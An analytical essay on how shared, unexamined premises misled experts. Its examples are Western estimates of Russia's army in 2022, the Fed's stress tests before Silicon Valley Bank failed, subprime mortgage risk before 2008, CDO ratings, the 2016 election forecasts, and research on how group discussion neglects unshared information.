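Britain, Canada and the United States already had better information, because the officers they had sent to train Ukrainian troops knew how well those troops could fight. According to the historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the foreword to the CSIS report, Britain filed the trainers' reports separately as records of defence cooperation, and nobody passed them to the people making strategic assessments. Two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, were considerably more hopeful about Ukraine than most specialists were.

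Cohen and O'Brien attribute the failure to the way the profession worked. The field of Russian military studies was large during the Cold War and shrank afterward. The few who remained mostly had degrees in political science and careers in think tanks. They cited one another approvingly and paid little attention to outsiders. Young researchers needed the support of leading figures, and much of the funding came from the US Department of Defense, which had little interest in hearing that Russia was weak. Cohen and O'Brien stress that they found no dishonesty or stupidity.

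Two published defences of the analysts predate the CSIS report and respond to 2022 articles by the same authors. Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, accepts that Western analysts overestimated the Russian army but blames much of the error on Russia's bizarre plan. Russia attacked on many fronts without a single commander and sent small units forward without artillery or infantry to protect them, against its own doctrine. Specialists had noticed the army's weaknesses in logistics and command but, in Dougherty's account, wrongly assumed that Russian leaders also knew about them and would choose a more modest war. Dougherty, a former Pentagon official, also argues that defence planners are safer overrating an enemy than underrating one.

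In reply to this kind of defence, Cohen and O'Brien argue in their report that a better plan would not have fixed the supply problems or made the armoured columns less vulnerable to ambush. They also see no sign that Russia's generals objected to the actual plan. More importantly here, Dougherty concedes that Pentagon analysts, in his experience, were "loath to revisit assumptions" because agreeing on them had taken months or years.

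The other defence contradicts the CSIS findings more directly. In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Renz (2023) argues that specialists were far from a consensus that Russia would win quickly. Policymakers and pundits had neglected Russia for years, then began to overestimate it after it seized Crimea in 2014. Specialists tried to restrain them. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll, for example, wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become a greater danger than underestimating it. In the months before the invasion, others expected Russia to have trouble with supplies, command and morale, and to meet popular resistance.

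How much Renz disagrees with Cohen and O'Brien depends on what the specialists doubted. Michael Kofman, one of the best known, thought most of the possible attacks looked "illogical and politically counterproductive". But someone can believe that Russia would gain nothing lasting from a war and still expect it to win the battles. Several of Renz's other examples, however, concern the army's performance, and they suggest that Cohen and O'Brien make the community sound more uniform than it was. Their evidence for consensus is largely quotations that they chose after they knew how the invasion had gone.

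The two sides nearly agree about Ukraine itself. Renz acknowledges that the West knew little about the Ukrainian army, and that knowing more might have stopped people from expecting a war of a few days. She objects only to blaming specialists on Russia, who mostly lacked the language and training to study another country. Her objection is fair, and it describes well how the mistake came about. Almost nobody had the job of studying the Ukrainian army, although the outcome of the war depended on both armies.

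The disputed question and the neglected premise also affected each other. The Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, held until January 2022 that a full invasion was unlikely because occupying Ukraine would be too great a burden for Russia. Its analysts misjudged what Russia would do partly because they saw difficulties that the Russian leadership did not. The Russian build-up proved them wrong on the disputed question, which may have made their estimate of the difficulties seem less credible too.

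*Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), by the political scientist Peter Rutland in The National Interest, reports that critics of Cohen and O'Brien accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. In October 2024 Russia still held about 18 per cent of Ukraine, down from a peak of 27 per cent. The analysts were badly wrong about the first weeks of the war, but their error does not show that the Russian army was weak in every kind of fighting.

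### Bank stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators began to test whether large banks could survive another one. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, imagines a few very bad years for the economy. It then estimates each bank's losses and checks whether the bank's capital, which is shareholders' money, would cover them.

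Banks, regulators and Congress argued about how harsh the stress tests should be and which banks should have to take them, but much less about what kind of trouble to prepare for. The 2022 test rested on the premise that a bank's worst years come in a deep recession, when borrowers default and interest rates are low.

The Federal Reserve applied that year's scenario to 33 banks. It projected losses of $612 billion, of which about three quarters came from loans and only 1 per cent from defaults on bonds and other securities. The banks' combined capital would fall from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, still well above the required minimum.

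The Fed makes its scenario more severe when the economy is doing well, so the 2022 version had a bigger rise in unemployment than the one before. But only the recession became more severe. Tully (2023), in *The Fed’s ‘stress tests’ were supposed to save banks*, compared the numbers the Fed published in February 2022 for the first quarter of 2023 with the actual figures.

| | Fed's baseline forecast | Fed's severe scenario | Actual figure, early 2023 |
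|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2.3% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Interest on three-month government debt | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Higher interest rates hurt a bank that owns old bonds. Suppose it paid $100 for a ten-year government bond that yields 1.5 per cent a year. If new ten-year bonds soon offer 4 per cent, a buyer will pay only about $80 for the old one. The bank can avoid the loss by waiting ten years for its $100, but if its depositors want their money now, it has to sell at the lower price. Falling rates make old bonds more valuable, so if a harsher recession in a stress test scenario pushes rates down further, it will tend to make a bank with many bonds look safer.

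Silicon Valley Bank held many such bonds when the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, a month after publishing the scenario. A year later, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed.

Silicon Valley Bank was not among the 33 banks tested, and had never taken a Fed stress test. In 2018, after smaller banks complained about the burden, Congress raised the asset threshold for the tests from $50 billion to $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's average assets reached the new threshold only at the end of 2021, and the Fed gave newcomers two or three years to prepare. After that, a bank of its size would have taken a test every second year.

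The 2022 stress test scenario would probably not have exposed the bank's weakness. It would have measured possible losses on the bank's loans in a recession with interest rates close to zero, but the danger was losses on its bonds with rates above 4 per cent. Many people blamed the law of 2018, and the old threshold would have brought the bank into the tests sooner. But the arguments about which banks to test and how deep a recession to imagine did not address the danger from higher rates.

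Tully describes the severe scenario as the worst future that the Fed thought possible. This is a little unfair, since a stress scenario is not a forecast and a deep recession was a sensible thing to prepare for. The Fed did forecast interest rates in its baseline scenario, and it was wrong by a large margin. Its more basic mistake was to judge the banks by a single kind of disaster. Some people had already thought of the risk from rising rates, since, as Tully notes, the law that established the tests had listed a jump in interest rates among the shocks to consider.

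When the bank failed, the authorities guaranteed all its deposits and offered other banks emergency loans. In February 2024 the Fed added an exploratory analysis to its annual test. Two of its four scenarios combined rising interest rates with a sudden increase in what banks must pay to keep their deposits. The Fed announced that the results would not affect how much capital any bank had to hold. The part of the 2024 test that did affect capital requirements again used a severe recession with falling interest rates.

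## Premises stated but judged almost certain: American house prices before 2007

In 2005, Wall Street analysts estimated how falling house prices would affect mortgage investments, and their estimates were fairly accurate. They went wrong by treating a national fall in house prices as a remote possibility. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 did not consider how rising interest rates would affect banks.

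These investments were backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories or other signs of risk. Banks pooled a few thousand of these loans at a time and sold investors slices of the repayments. Holders of the lowest-rated slice took the first losses, and holders of the top slice lost nothing until losses had wiped out every slice below.

House prices mattered more to these investors than the borrowers' incomes did. A borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house and repay the loan, as long as the house is worth more than the debt. If its price falls below the debt, the lender has to take a house that won't cover the loan.

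### The Lehman Brothers scenarios

On 15 August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published loss forecasts for a typical pool of that year's subprime loans under five house-price scenarios, each with a probability. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reported the scenarios without naming the bank. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) named Lehman and printed the figures in the first three columns below.

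| House prices | Share of the loans' value lost | Lehman's probability | Probability if a fall is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 1.4% | 15% | 8% |
| Rise 8% a year | 3.2% | 15% | 8% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 5.6% | 50% | 26% |
| No change for three years, then rise 5% a year | 11.1% | 15% | 8% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 17.1% | 5% | 50% |
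| Expected loss | | 6.0% | 11.3% |

To get the expected loss, multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. With Lehman's weights:

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0

Earlier subprime pools had typically lost 1 to 6 per cent, and at that level even the lower-rated slices made money. The last column is an invented alternative that raises the chance of falling prices from 5 to 50 per cent and shrinks the other four probabilities in proportion. With Lehman's loss estimates unchanged, the expected loss nearly doubles.

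The whole difference comes from one number. Write v for the probability that prices fall. The average loss across the other four scenarios is 5.4 per cent, so:

expected loss = 5.4 + 11.7v

Here v is the vulnerability of the premise that house prices will not fall. The 11.7 percentage points are the premise's load, measured in losses instead of probability. Lehman's analysts estimated the load well but v poorly.

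The average understates the effect on many investors. Foote and colleagues note that a loss of 17.1 per cent would wipe out all but the highest-rated slices of most pools. For someone holding a middle slice, increasing v from 5 to 50 per cent therefore raised the chance of losing everything from one in twenty to one in two.

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in Lehman's worst scenario, labelled "meltdown". By 2012 the forecast loss on a group of pools containing mostly loans from late 2005 was about 22 per cent.

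The economist Deborah Lucas pointed out in a comment published with the 2008 paper that one crash does not prove 5 per cent was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. To call the number a mistake, we need evidence that analysts could have had at the time.

### Why a national fall seemed remote

Gerardi and colleagues separated two mistakes that analysts might have made. If f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, then:

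df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Analysts could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to prices (df/dp) or where prices were heading (dp/dt).

Analysts could have estimated in advance how foreclosures would respond to falling prices. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to Massachusetts homes using data from 2000 to 2004, when prices there only rose, and then fed in the prices that followed. The model predicted about 85 per cent of the foreclosures that had occurred by the end of 2007 among homes bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 per cent among those bought in 2005.

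Most of the banks had worked out for themselves how late payments responded to house prices. In April 2006, analysts at JPMorgan compared the two across cities. In Greeley, Colorado, prices had risen only 6 per cent since borrowers took out their loans, and 20 per cent of the loans were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88 per cent and 2 per cent of the loans were behind. Extending JPMorgan's estimates to a 20 per cent fall in prices implies that 35 per cent of loans would be behind, and the actual figure in 2008 was 39 per cent. At UBS, a presentation on subprime securities in autumn 2005 had the subtitle "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices".

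The rating agency Standard & Poor's was an exception. In September 2005 it tested a 30 per cent fall in house prices for half the loans in a pool and a 10 per cent fall for the rest, and predicted losses of only 5.8 per cent. Analysts at one of the banks protested that their own estimate was more than twice as high. Yet both the agency and the bank were optimistic about subprime lending. They disagreed about how much damage such a fall in prices would do, but neither thought it very likely.

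In December 2005, that bank's analysts explained their confidence. American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Prices had fallen in some regions, but only during deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a recession soon.

These arguments were reasonable, but they only weakly supported a low probability of a fall. Three decades without a fall is a short record, and it included no boom like this one. After inflation, prices rose 1.4 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000, then more than 7 per cent a year for the next five years. The analysts needed to know how often prices fall after a rise like that, but they looked at how often prices fall in general.

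Analysts at another bank noticed a further weakness in the record. It looked reassuring only in dollars unadjusted for inflation, and after adjustment, house prices had often fallen. Borrowers owe dollars, so a fall hidden by inflation does little harm to lenders. But it shows that houses can lose value, and with lower inflation the same loss would appear in dollars too. Even so, the worst case in a report from the same bank a few weeks later was that prices would grow by 0 to 5 per cent a year.

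Not everyone shared the premise. Academic economists disagreed about whether houses were overvalued, and some investors bet heavily on a fall. But the banks' analysts still held the belief after the first bad news. JPMorgan's team titled its December 2006 update "More widespread declines with early stabilization signs". The September 2007 title described prices as "Near bottom", and the November title began with "UGLY!"

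### Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole

Twelve days after Lehman's analysts published their scenarios, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for a conference on the legacy of Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave them a reason to distrust small probabilities in finance.

*Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) begins with how investment managers are paid. Investors rush into funds that beat their rivals and are slower to leave funds that do badly, so a manager gains more from success than he loses from failure. This encourages managers to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do. A manager who sells guarantees against a company's default, for example, collects fees year after year and looks skilful until the company defaults. If his rivals take the same risk, he need not fear looking worse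 than them.

Rajan thought banks still carried these risks after selling loans to others, since they usually kept the part of each package that took the first losses. He also warned against taking comfort from calm years: "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". He proposed that managers keep perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

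People later gave Rajan slightly too much credit for predicting the crisis. He focused more on pay and hidden risk than on house prices, and he described the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" as greater than before but still small. He had, however, explained why a whole industry might accept a number like Lehman's 5 per cent without investigating it.

Kohn (2005), a governor of the Federal Reserve, responded at the same meeting in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He said the "Greenspan doctrine", his term for Greenspan's faith in private interest and technological change in a stable economy, had influenced his view of Rajan's paper.

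The IMF was Rajan's own institution, but its evaluators found "no follow up on Rajan's analysis and concerns", as quoted in SBS's *IMF 'ignored warnings on coming crisis'*. He had presented the speech as his personal view, which presumably made it easier to ignore.

The Fund's preoccupation with the dollar was part of the reason, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office also blamed how the Fund operated. Senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Many of the Fund's economists regarded finance as a side issue, and the models they most admired barely included it. Departments worked in isolation, and nearly half of the country economists who answered a survey seldom or never used the Fund's own reports on financial stability. Missing data was not the main obstacle, since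 the Fund estimated the financial sector's losses in April 2008 without any additional access to data.

In partial defence, IMF staff (2011) responded to the evaluation by pointing out that they had cited many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but had "incorrectly judged their systemic importance". Lehman's analysts made the same mistake when they listed the danger in their table but gave it too little weight.

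### Incentives and fraud

Many people doubt that so many professionals sincerely misjudged the housing market. The best-known rival explanation is that brokers talked borrowers into loans they could not afford, and bankers sold the loans to investors who did not understand them. On this account, neither brokers nor bankers cared whether borrowers repaid, because they had passed the risk to someone else.

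Lucas argued that analysts' reports are poor evidence of what anyone believed, because banks use them to sell securities, and reporting a high probability of a crash would have amounted to advising investors not to buy. Lucas thought many investors had knowingly taken the risk. By 2004, the extra interest that investors demanded on risky debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, even as companies were issuing more of it.

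Other economists who discussed the 2008 paper raised related objections. Nicholas Souleles suggested that some lenders might have foreseen the defaults but expected others to bear the cost. Austan Goolsbee pointed to buyers who fraudulently said they would live in the homes, since people abandon a second home more readily than the one they live in.

Foote and colleagues argue mainly against the story that insiders cheated outsiders. Of the borrowers who lost their homes to foreclosure between 2007 and 2010, 84 per cent had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Only 12 per cent had a higher one, so payments that jumped after a cheap introductory period explain few of the foreclosures. Investors received details of individual loans, including codes showing whether anyone had checked the borrower's income, so they knew when they were buying unchecked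 loans.

Foote and colleagues' best evidence is who lost money. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Executives at Bear Stearns, the firm most closely associated with subprime lending, had put their own money into its mortgage funds. One of the biggest winners, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, had never traded mortgages before and made $15 billion by betting on a fall. They also cite research finding that managers who worked in mortgage securities were no less likely than other people to buy houses at the peak. This is a good answer to Lucas's doubts about the reports, because the managers had no sales reason to buy their own homes.

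This evidence makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole saw the crash coming and sold the risk to investors who did not. It is weaker evidence against Rajan's argument about pay. A bank can lose billions after its employees have collected several years of bonuses, and people who earn bonuses from a boom have little reason to ask whether the chance of a crash is really only 5 per cent. Foote and colleagues allow that incentives inside the banks may have mattered. Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports saying that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out certain slices, while their bank was investing heavily in securities built from such slices.

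Sincere error probably explains most of the 5 per cent figure, and incentives help explain why it went unchallenged. Even if Lucas is right that the figure was partly salesmanship, the lesson for anyone listing premises is much the same. Lehman's analysts had written the premise down, worked out what would happen if it failed and attached a probability, but a reader who trusted that probability would still have bought the securities.

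Such a reader could have asked how large v would have to be to change the decision. Suppose an investor can afford an expected loss of at most 8 per cent. The expected loss, 5.4 + 11.7v, reaches 8 when v is about 0.22. The investor therefore only needs to know whether the chance of a national fall is safely below 22 per cent, and the record since 1972 contained too little evidence to settle that after such a boom.

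Foote and colleagues would rely even less on the estimate. They compare bubbles to earthquakes, which nobody can predict but builders can prepare for, and suggest asking whether a bank could survive a 20 per cent fall in house prices, however remote it seems. If it could, the bank depends less on the premise that prices will not fall, and misjudging the probability of a fall does less damage.

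## The premise that errors are independent: mortgage securities and the 2016 election forecasts

Lehman's analysts estimated the average loss on a pool of mortgages. The banks that cut such pools into slices, and the agencies that rated the slices, also needed to know how likely the loans were to default at the same time. Election forecasters face the same problem when they average polls, because the polls may all be wrong in the same direction. In both fields, the premise about how strongly errors are correlated is often one number in a computer program, which few people who rely on the result see.

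### Making safe securities out of risky loans

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays $1 if at least one does.

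If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. The junior tranche carries most of the risk and fails 19 per cent of the time. But if the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 per cent of the time and is no safer than a single bond. For a correlation of ρ between the defaults:

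chance that the senior tranche fails = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two bonds each have a 10 per cent chance of default, a correlation of 0.1 between their defaults nearly doubles the chance that both default, from 1 to 1.9 per cent. Studying each bond separately would not reveal the added risk.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many bonds or loans and divides the pool into tranches. Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many CDOs and divided them again, which produced a "CDO-squared". Many CDOs based on subprime mortgages were in effect CDO-squareds, because the mortgage bonds in them were already tranches of earlier pools.

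Coval and his co-authors simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 per cent of the pool, the middle tranche absorbed the next 6 per cent, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points. They rated each tranche by comparing its simulated default rate with the default record of corporate bonds. Finally, they varied the correlation between defaults within the original pools.

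| Tranche | Rating if correlation is 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, ordinary CDO | AAA | A | BBB |
| Middle, CDO-squared | AAA | B | C |
| Senior, CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA |

The bonds are equally likely to default in every column, but doubling the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 drops the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from the highest rating to far below investment grade. The senior tranches lose much less, and even the one that loses its AAA rating keeps nearly all of its expected payoff.

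Misjudging the chance of default had a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised it from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the same middle tranche fell from AAA to BBB. Correlation alone therefore does not explain the collapse of real mortgage securities. But a national fall in house prices makes each loan more likely to default and also makes the loans default together. The simulation also understates the risk because it treats the 40 pools as unrelated, while real mortgage pools often held loans from the same regions and years.

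The rating agency Fitch used the history of corporate bonds to estimate that an AAA security had a 0.19 per cent chance of defaulting within ten years. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans. Twenty-seven of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year fell from AAA to junk. Many defaults followed the downgrades. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's had given AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 per cent of them defaulted.

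The agencies had built their reputations on rating single companies, which they could do without considering correlation. Benmelech and Dlugosz, two economists who studied the downgrades, offer what they call anecdotal evidence that the agencies relied too heavily on models that left out economy-wide causes of default. Banks designed CDOs to suit these models, so the mistake recurred in each new CDO.

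Some of the people involved knew that the models were flawed. In April 2007 an analyst at one rating agency complained to a colleague that the agency's model missed half the risk of a deal, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2006 Moody's had earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating such products. As with Lehman's 5 per cent, money helps to explain why nobody corrected the number.

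### What ten polls are worth

People average estimates for much the same reason that banks pool loans, hoping that the individual errors will cancel out. Suppose there are n estimates, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

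The same expression can be split into two parts:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

The second part shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first part, ρσ², comes from the error all the estimates share and stays the same however many estimates people add.

Suppose ten polls show a candidate 3 points ahead on average, and each poll's lead has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. The lead is then 2.4 standard errors above zero, and the candidate's chance of winning is about 99 per cent, assuming the errors are normally distributed and the polls are the only evidence. If the correlation between each pair of polls' errors is 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 3 points, and the chance of winning is about 84 per cent.

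| Correlation between errors | Standard error with 10 polls | Chance of winning with 10 polls | Chance of winning with 1,000 polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 points | 92% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 84% | 86% |

Comparing the polls with one another will not reveal the shared error, because their differences reflect only the errors they do not share. If all ten pollsters miss the same voters, their results may agree closely and still be wrong.

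### The forecasts of 2016

Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters using much the same polls gave Hillary Clinton anything from a 71 to a more than 99 per cent chance of beating Donald Trump. Drew Linzer, whose forecast for Daily Kos gave Clinton 88 per cent, wrote in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that every model based on polls had the same best guess, a Clinton victory with 323 of the 538 electoral votes. Trump won with 306. FiveThirtyEight had given him a 29 per cent chance because it trusted the polls less.

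Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium was among the most confident forecasters. Two days before the vote, he explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) how he had arrived at a 98 to 99 per cent chance of a Clinton win. He calculated that all the state polls would have to move 2.6 points in the same direction to produce a tie, and judged that the expected error of this kind was less than one point. He wrote that an expected error of 1.1 points would have given 95 per cent, and that only an expected error of 5 points would have made him as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight.

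Wang had some evidence that the shared error would be small. Over the previous six presidential elections, the average error had been 0.6 points. But six elections are a short record, as are three decades of rising house prices. He also thought he could detect shared error from day-to-day movement in the lead, but an error that stays the same all year, because every pollster reaches too few voters of one kind, causes no such movement.

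In a later post on the Princeton Election Consortium site, Wang called his setting "a mistake" and said that in the spring it "did not seem like the critical assumption". He wrote that an expected error of two points would have given Clinton a 68 per cent chance of winning, but that figure uses a final lead of 1.1 points, not the 2.6 he had reported two days before the election. With the larger lead and the same two-point error, his method gives about 86 per cent. On those figures, his treatment of shared error accounts for roughly half of the gap between his 99 per cent and FiveThirtyEight's 71.

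Natalie Jackson's model at HuffPost gave Clinton a 98 per cent chance of winning. After the election, Jackson wrote that she had trusted the polls because they consistently showed Clinton ahead in the states she needed. She had argued publicly with Silver about his doubts, and now conceded that he had been "absolutely correct about the possibility of systematic polling errors". Linzer tested whether a few bad firms were to blame. He reran his model without the two largest pollsters, which had supplied 29 per cent of his data, and the forecast barely changed.

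FiveThirtyEight may also have benefited from how it adjusted individual polls. According to Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016), these adjustments favoured Trump by about 1.5 points on average. In the example of ten polls with a correlation of 0.5, taking 1.5 points off the lead would lower the leader's chance of winning from 84 to 69 per cent. But Linzer observed that the models had the same best guess, which suggests that the adjustments were not the main difference between them.

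Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under a forecast that gave him a 29 per cent chance as under one that gave him 1 per cent. That is considerable evidence against the more confident forecasts, though one election cannot prove that 29 per cent was the right number.

### What the polls missed

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, had already appointed a committee to assess the year's polls. Its report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues), found that the national polls had done well. They showed Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. State polls missed the margin by 5.1 points on average and, after errors in opposite directions cancelled out, overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points. In Wisconsin, polls in the last two weeks had her ahead by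 2 to 12 points, but she narrowly lost.

The committee found good evidence for two causes that would affect many polls at once. About 13 per cent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by almost 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. Earlier polls could not have measured those decisions. Graduates were also more willing to answer polls and more likely to support Clinton, but many state pollsters did not correct for having too many graduates in their samples.

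Errors were shared between states as well as between polls. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. Suppose a forecaster had given him a one-in-five chance in each. His chance of winning all three would be 1 in 125 if the results were independent, but 1 in 5 if the polls in all three states were either right or wrong together.

Forecasters could have learned from earlier elections how large such errors tend to be. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 state polls from 1998 to 2014 with the results of 608 elections. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points in a candidate's share of the vote, roughly twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied. The polls for a given election shared an error of about 2 points on average, or about 4 points in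 the lead. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues attribute this shared error partly to pollsters having trouble reaching the same groups and using similar rules to guess who will vote. Polls were more accurate for presidential races than for Senate and governor's races, which partly excuses Wang's forecast.

Past elections don't show which direction the shared error will take. Kennedy's committee compared it to a coin flip, since polls had overstated the Republicans in 2000 and 2012. In *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025), Han, Gelman and Vehtari ran a model developed for *The Economist* on the 2016 polls. The model allows for shared error but sets its expected value to zero. Changing that value by about one point of vote share moved a substantial number of electoral votes from one candidate to the other, and they concluded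 that a forecast of "80%+" can depend heavily on the choice of zero. They also point out that the polls of a single election can't show how large the shared error is. If the error is equally likely to go in either direction, zero is a sensible expected value, and the forecaster has to allow for a large enough error both ways.

Knowing about the problem did not cure it. In 2020, AAPOR found, the error in the national polls was the largest in 40 years.

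### Agreement among experts

The formula applies to experts as well as polls. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide less information than two independent ones would, and adding more experts never raises the total above that of two independent ones.

For a yes-or-no question the effect can be far greater. Suppose each of ten experts has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and all ten say yes. If they judge independently, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four, and together they multiply the odds by about a million. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the experts share a false premise that would lead them all to say yes whatever the truth, their agreement multiplies the odds by only about two. Even if that chance is 1 per cent, it multiplies them by only about 12.

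Investors in mortgage securities had this kind of agreement. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80 per cent of the tranches they studied had ratings from two or three agencies. But the rating tools of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all used versions of the same model of how defaults are connected, so an investor who checked one agency's rating against another's was partly checking the model against itself.

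A source with different errors is worth more than many additional opinions of the same kind. In the example with ten polls and a correlation of 0.5, adding any number of polls would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.8 points. Adding one estimate from another kind of evidence would reduce it to 2.4, even if that estimate were only as accurate as a single poll, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the polls. The officers who had trained Ukrainian troops could have offered this kind of separate evidence in 2022.

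## Why debate leaves shared premises alone, and how much is hindsight

The officers who trained Ukrainian troops had evidence that the forecasters lacked, and it never reached the debate. Experiments on small groups suggest that discussion often fails to bring out evidence that only some members have, even when everyone is in the same room and wants the right answer.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

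Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

In some groups every member read everything, while in the others Stasser and Titus divided the information among the four members so that A looked worse than he was. Each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members saw the same good point. Together, the four still had all the information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can discover the best choice only by pooling what they know. The researchers warned the students that others in their group might have different information.

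| What the members read | Students preferring A before discussion | Students preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Parts that made B look best | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Parts that made B look best to two members and C to the other two | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Of the 38 groups whose members had only partial information, 18 per cent chose A. Discussion left the students slightly less favourable to him than before.

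Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each student who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of remembering and mentioning it, the fact has a 30 per cent chance of coming up when only one student knows it and a 76 per cent chance when all four do. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, students with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most had read those points at the start.

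The last row of the table is the most relevant to expert debates. Stasser and Titus had expected the disagreement between B's supporters and C's supporters to make the groups search harder and so discover A, but it did not help at all. Seven groups with partial information did choose A, but each happened to start with at least two members who favoured him. Supporters of B and C could argue at length while agreeing that A did not deserve much attention.

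*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Research reviewed in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* suggests that larger groups are not reliably better. They talk longer but spend a larger share of the discussion on what everyone knows.

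In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups that could earn money by choosing well still picked an inferior option most of the time, so indifference to who wins an imaginary election probably doesn't fully explain students' poor choices.

Unlike four students in a room, the members of a profession have years to work on a question, and they can publish what they know and look up what they don't. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a committee drafting an estimate than about a whole field. They also apply only when somebody in the group has a fact that counts against the premise. Doctors could not have learned about stomach bacteria by sharing what they knew before anyone had looked for them.

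### Careers and shared mistakes

Speaking up did not hurt the students, but it might hurt a professional. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations can have good reason to ignore their own information and copy one another.

In their model, two managers, Ruth and Karl, decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each has done private research, which came out either favourable or unfavourable, and Karl sees Ruth's decision before making his own. Some managers are able and their research tends to be right, while the others' research is worthless. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Employers judge them later, when everyone can see how the project turned out.

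Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding* (2011) that able managers observe "a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. A surprise that misleads one able manager will therefore probably mislead the other able ones.

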